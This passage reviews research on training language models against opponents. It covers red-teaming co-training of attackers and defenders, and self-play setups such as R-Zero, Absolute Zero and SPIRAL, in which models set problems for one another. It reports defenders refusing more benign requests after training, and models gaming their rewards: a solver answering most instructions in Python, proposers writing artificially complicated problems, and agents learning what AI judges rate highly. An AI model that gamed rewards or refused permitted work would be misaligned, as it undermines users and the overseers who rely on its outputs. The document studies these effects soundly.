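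These checks rule out blanket refusal, but a defender can still refuse more benign requests after training. AdvGRPO's safest defender answered 88.8% of a harder set of benign requests, down from 99.2% before training. Self-RedTeam lowered this share from 99.2% to 80.6% for a Llama model whose safety training had been removed beforehand. Results can also depend on who runs the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduce figures from the developers of a rival method, who found that a 7B model trained with Self-RedTeam answered 82.8% of XSTest questions, not 96.0%.

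### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about attack diversity partly because they make different comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that co-training produced more varied attacks than training against a frozen defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks became less varied as co-training went on. In Tava's runs, both findings held at iteration 12, but only the second held by iteration 24. A run that is short, or that stops before the attacker has become very successful, could therefore wrongly suggest that co-training solves the problem of low attack diversity.

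The most plausible reason for GPT-Red's better results is that it trained against several defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues and Tava each co-trained their attackers with a single defender, and OpenAI also found that attackers used a narrower range of attacks when it did this. An attacker with one opponent can keep using whatever works best, but no single attack earns the full reward against several defenders with different weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues had a similar reason for training AlphaStar against a league of opponents. The variety is in the defenders for GPT-Red and in the attacks for PIPETTE.

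Scale may matter as well. GPT-Red started as a much more capable model, trained on many more kinds of task, and could test its ideas on the defender before committing to one. OpenAI changed all of this along with the number of defenders, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI's evidence of diversity is also less systematic than Tava's, consisting mainly of the researchers' reading of the attacks and the finding that attacks on one defender often failed on another.

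The tests of the defenders differ even more. GPT-5.6 was tested against the attacker whose output it had trained on, and AdvGRPO's defenders were tested against fixed collections of attacks. PIPETTE's defenders were tested against searches that made up to 250 attempts per task. The full method, which also improves the defender's training, reduced the searches' success rate against one 20-billion-parameter model from 92.5% to 10%, but the attacker had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find more successful attacks. Because the tests differ so much, a success rate of 4% in one and 10% in another doesn't show which model is more robust.

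A fairly small experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations by varying the number of defenders, keeping the attacker, the judge and the amount of training fixed, and repeating each version with several seeds. Training a new attacker against each finished defender would then show whether more varied attacks had removed more of the defender's weaknesses.

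## Language models that set themselves opponents to gain ability

The loop that trains an attacker against a defender can also train a model to reason. One copy of the model writes problems for another to solve, or two copies play a game against each other. Developers then test the model on benchmarks of maths, coding or general reasoning. The benchmarks stay the same while the opponents change, so a rising benchmark score is better evidence of progress than a rising win rate.

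### How hard a problem should be

An attacker that always succeeds has found a weakness, but a solver learns nothing from a proposer that writes only unsolvable problems. Suppose the solver gets a problem right with probability p, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same problem, so problems that the solver gets right about half the time provide the most training signal.

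Three projects rewarded the proposer differently. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the largest reward when half of the solver's answers matched its most common answer. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave larger rewards for harder tasks, but none if the solver always failed or always succeeded. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the game zero-sum, so the proposer gained whatever the solver lost.

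| Solver's success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | R-Zero: 1 − 2\|p − ½\| | Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 at the extremes | Language Self-Play: −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but by their formula a task solved once in ten attempts earns almost twice as much as one solved half the time. In Language Self-Play, an impossible task earns the most of all. (Its solver gets a graded score from another model, so the last column treats that score as a success rate.)

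### Marking answers by running code

In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves tasks about short Python programs. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the solver might have to predict the output for the input 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from pairs such as 3 → 7 and 5 → 11. The system runs each proposed program twice to check that it works and gives the same result, and runs code to mark the solver's answers. Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

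In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the average score across coding and maths benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, from 40.2 to 50.4 for a 7B model, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for a 14B model. Most of the 7B model's gain was in maths, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code. On tests similar to the training tasks, the 3B model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 steps.

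The 7B coding model also scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model trained on problems collected by people, but that earlier model had started from the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B. From the same starting point, Absolute Zero scored 46.8 and the earlier model 48.6, so training on self-made tasks worked almost as well as training on human-collected ones.

Training the proposer contributed little. When the team trained the model only as a solver and just prompted it to write tasks, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The proposer may still have improved in that run, because it shared the solver's weights. The average fell further, to 43.8, when the team instead removed the step in which the proposer sees earlier tasks and has to write something different.

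### Marking answers by majority vote

R-Zero trains two separate copies of a model, a proposer and a solver, on maths questions, and nothing outside the models checks the answers. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The p in R-Zero's reward is the share of answers that match this label, so it measures how consistent the solver is, and a consistent solver can be wrong. The system keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, and trains the solver to give that answer.

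The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with the share of correct labels in samples of 200 questions. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which labels were correct.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average maths score | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| Correct labels | – | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |

More than four fifths of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth round erased more than a third of that gain. A 0.6B model peaked after one round. Models of every size declined in this test, but larger ones did so later. On a broader average that includes general reasoning, the *R-Zero* project page shows the 4B model peaking after two rounds and an 8B model still improving after three.

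An early sign of trouble appeared when Huang and colleagues then trained the models on human-labelled maths problems. The 4B model scored 48.99 with this training alone, 51.34 when two rounds of R-Zero came first, and only 49.62 when three did. The third round had slightly improved the model's own maths score but apparently made it a worse starting point for further training. The 8B model did not show this reversal.

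### Letting game rules decide

The rules of a game determine who won, so nobody has to supply the right answer. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of the game), and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game.

Training by self-play on three games for 400 steps raised Qwen3-4B's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5, and the 8B model's from 39.5 to 49.6. The 4B model reached only 39.7 when trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It reached 43.4 through self-play on Kuhn poker alone, so the other two games added about one point. Liu, Yu and colleagues also report that training against fixed opponents failed because the model learned to exploit their unchanging strategies.

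Training on a three-card poker game surprisingly improves results on competition maths, perhaps partly because these models could already do more than their first scores suggested. The large gains came from base models, which have had no training in following instructions. A Llama model with such training gained only 2.0 points. Self-play may have partly taught the base models to reason at length and finish with a clear answer. Repeating the training with randomly chosen winners would show how much of the gain depends on playing well.

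Self-play with a single network needed a correction for games in which one role has an advantage. Suppose the player who moves first wins 60% of games and loses 20%. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. Comparing every result with the overall average of zero would reinforce ordinary play by the first player and discourage equally good play by the second. SPIRAL instead compares each result with a running average for that game and role. Without this correction, the model began leaving its reasoning blank after about 200 steps and lost its ability to generalise.

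### Scoring by another model

Language Self-Play covers open-ended instructions, where no program or rule can check the responses. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, writes the instructions and responds to them, and a separate reward model scores the responses. Kuba and colleagues compared the trained model with the original, using GPT-4o as the judge. A model compared with itself would win a third of the time. The self-play model won 40.6% of its comparisons, and a model trained on Alpaca, an existing collection of instructions, won 40.9%.

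After 500 training iterations, a typical instruction asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, one asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. In some runs, the game eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense".

### Why the gains stop

Falling label accuracy may have caused R-Zero's fall in the fourth round. If GPT-4o's answers were right, then by the third round training rewarded a wrong answer on 37% of the questions. Label accuracy fell because the proposer earns most for questions on which the solver gives conflicting answers, where a majority vote is least reliable. An ambiguous question with two natural readings could split the answers evenly and earn the proposer the full reward. The decline in label accuracy is too large to be chance, but its timing doesn't prove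 that it caused the fourth-round fall, since the questions were changing too.

R-Zero's filter is a partial remedy. It drops questions on which fewer than three answers agree, and many of these are badly posed. Without the filter, the average score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in maths and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human examples and mixes human problems into the solver's training.

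A proposer can also repeat itself, as the attackers in red-teaming did when they settled on a few tactics. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, and removing this penalty lowered its maths score by 3.3 points, about half of the total gain. But the penalty compares wording, so a proposer can avoid it by rewording the same problem. *R-Diverse* (2026) and *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) address this loss of variety. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) instead records why and how often the solver fails, then directs some of the new questions at those causes and leaves the proposer free to explore with the rest. With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 4.5 points higher than R-Zero in maths.

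*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) preserves variety by storing strategies. A language model writes agents as computer programs, either for a pursuit game called Car Tag or for a simulation in which an attacker tries to jailbreak a chatbot. The researchers tried one method that improves the programs through competition alone and another that collects new strategies regardless of quality. The method they consider most promising combines the two and builds an archive of strategies that are both strong and different from one another. Such archives usually accept a new strategy if it is unlike anything stored or if it outperforms the stored strategy it most resembles. *Digital Red Queen* used a similar method within each round of its search for Core War programs.

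Disengagement, which stalled simulated evolution when one population won every contest, occurs here when problems are much too easy or too hard. If every response scores about equally badly, as might happen in the submarine task, the solver has nothing to learn from. Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward for problems at either extreme, and R-Zero also removes them from the training data. The filter experiment can't show how much this helps, because the same filter removes badly posed questions. Games between copies of one model largely avoid disengagement, since both sides are equally skilled.

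Either player can also game its reward. With one reward model, Kuba and colleagues' solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not that was useful. The researchers then had the original model grade each exchange on a seven-point scale, with points for a clear instruction and a helpful reply, and added the grade to both players' rewards. They report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely". In their benchmark comparison, though, the win rate was 40.6% with the grade and 40.1% without it, a difference too small to show much.

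In the longest of these runs, the proposer gamed its reward even though nobody could fake an answer. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They argue that self-play stalls in long runs because the proposer learns to write artificially complicated problems that are difficult but don't help the solver improve. To address this, they give the model a third role as a guide, which scores each problem by how natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver hasn't yet solved.

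With the guide, self-play passed the plateau of the best ordinary reinforcement learning run in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, the 7B model solved more problems than a 671B model given four attempts at each. This doesn't make the 7B model the better prover in general, because the guide had steered it towards particular target problems. But its gains did accumulate over far more rounds than R-Zero's.

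### Whether an external check is enough

An external check, such as running code, applying the rules of a game or verifying a proof, prevents most wrong labels. The Lean experiments show that it doesn't prevent the other failures, because a problem can have a verified solution and still be useless for training.

Early gains do not depend on such a check either. Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero on four starting models, and R-Zero scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher in maths on all of them. The comparison favours R-Zero because R-Zero trained on maths, while Absolute Zero trained on code. It also used R-Zero's results after three rounds, when the 4B model was at its peak. It is therefore weak evidence of which method would be ahead after ten rounds, when unreliable labels should matter more.

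The 2026 paper *Survive or Collapse* comes closer to isolating the effect. It distinguishes a check on which tasks enter the training data from a check on the reward. With a strict filter on the data, training stayed stable under every reward tested, including one that measured only whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. Without the filter, none of the rewards kept it stable. Giving the proposer access to correct answers even sped up the collapse if the solver's reward still came from self-agreement. The proposer then concentrated on clean tasks, where the solver settled fastest into consistent but wrong answers.

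These results suggest that the choice of training data matters more than the accuracy of the reward. R-Zero also filters its data, but by how often the solver's answers agree with each other, which doesn't establish that a question makes sense or that its label is right. Researchers could test whether wrong labels are the main cause of the fourth-round drop in score by rerunning R-Zero and discarding every question whose label a stronger model disputes. If the score still fell, wrong labels would not be the main cause.

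*Survive or Collapse* also reports that as the filter became looser, the measures taken during training became unreliable well before accuracy on validation tasks fell. A developer who loosened the filter until accuracy dropped would therefore already be unable to judge the run from its training curves.

### When the evaluator changes too

No program can mark a scientific paper, and a fixed AI judge eventually stops distinguishing between good papers and better ones. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by a team at Cambridge and several partners, describes a system in which the evaluator improves along with the agents. The agents edit their own code, test the new versions and keep the better ones. The evaluator stays fixed during each phase so that scores from the same phase are comparable. At the end of a phase, a new evaluator can replace the old one if it does better on examples with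 trusted answers. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores.

The approach also held up on tasks that have correct answers. Coding agents developed this way beat those from an earlier self-improvement method on both coding benchmarks. According to the University of Cambridge's own account, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, evaluators trained to grade mathematical proofs became 9% more accurate.

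The evidence for the paper-writing agents is weaker. A varied panel of AI judges accepted their papers about 1.8 times as often as those of the comparison agents, but agents that evolve against AI evaluators may learn what such evaluators rate highly instead of how to do better science. The trusted examples protect against this only partly, because an evaluator can do well on them and still have faults they don't cover. The team describes the work as preliminary and says longer runs are needed to find the method's limits.
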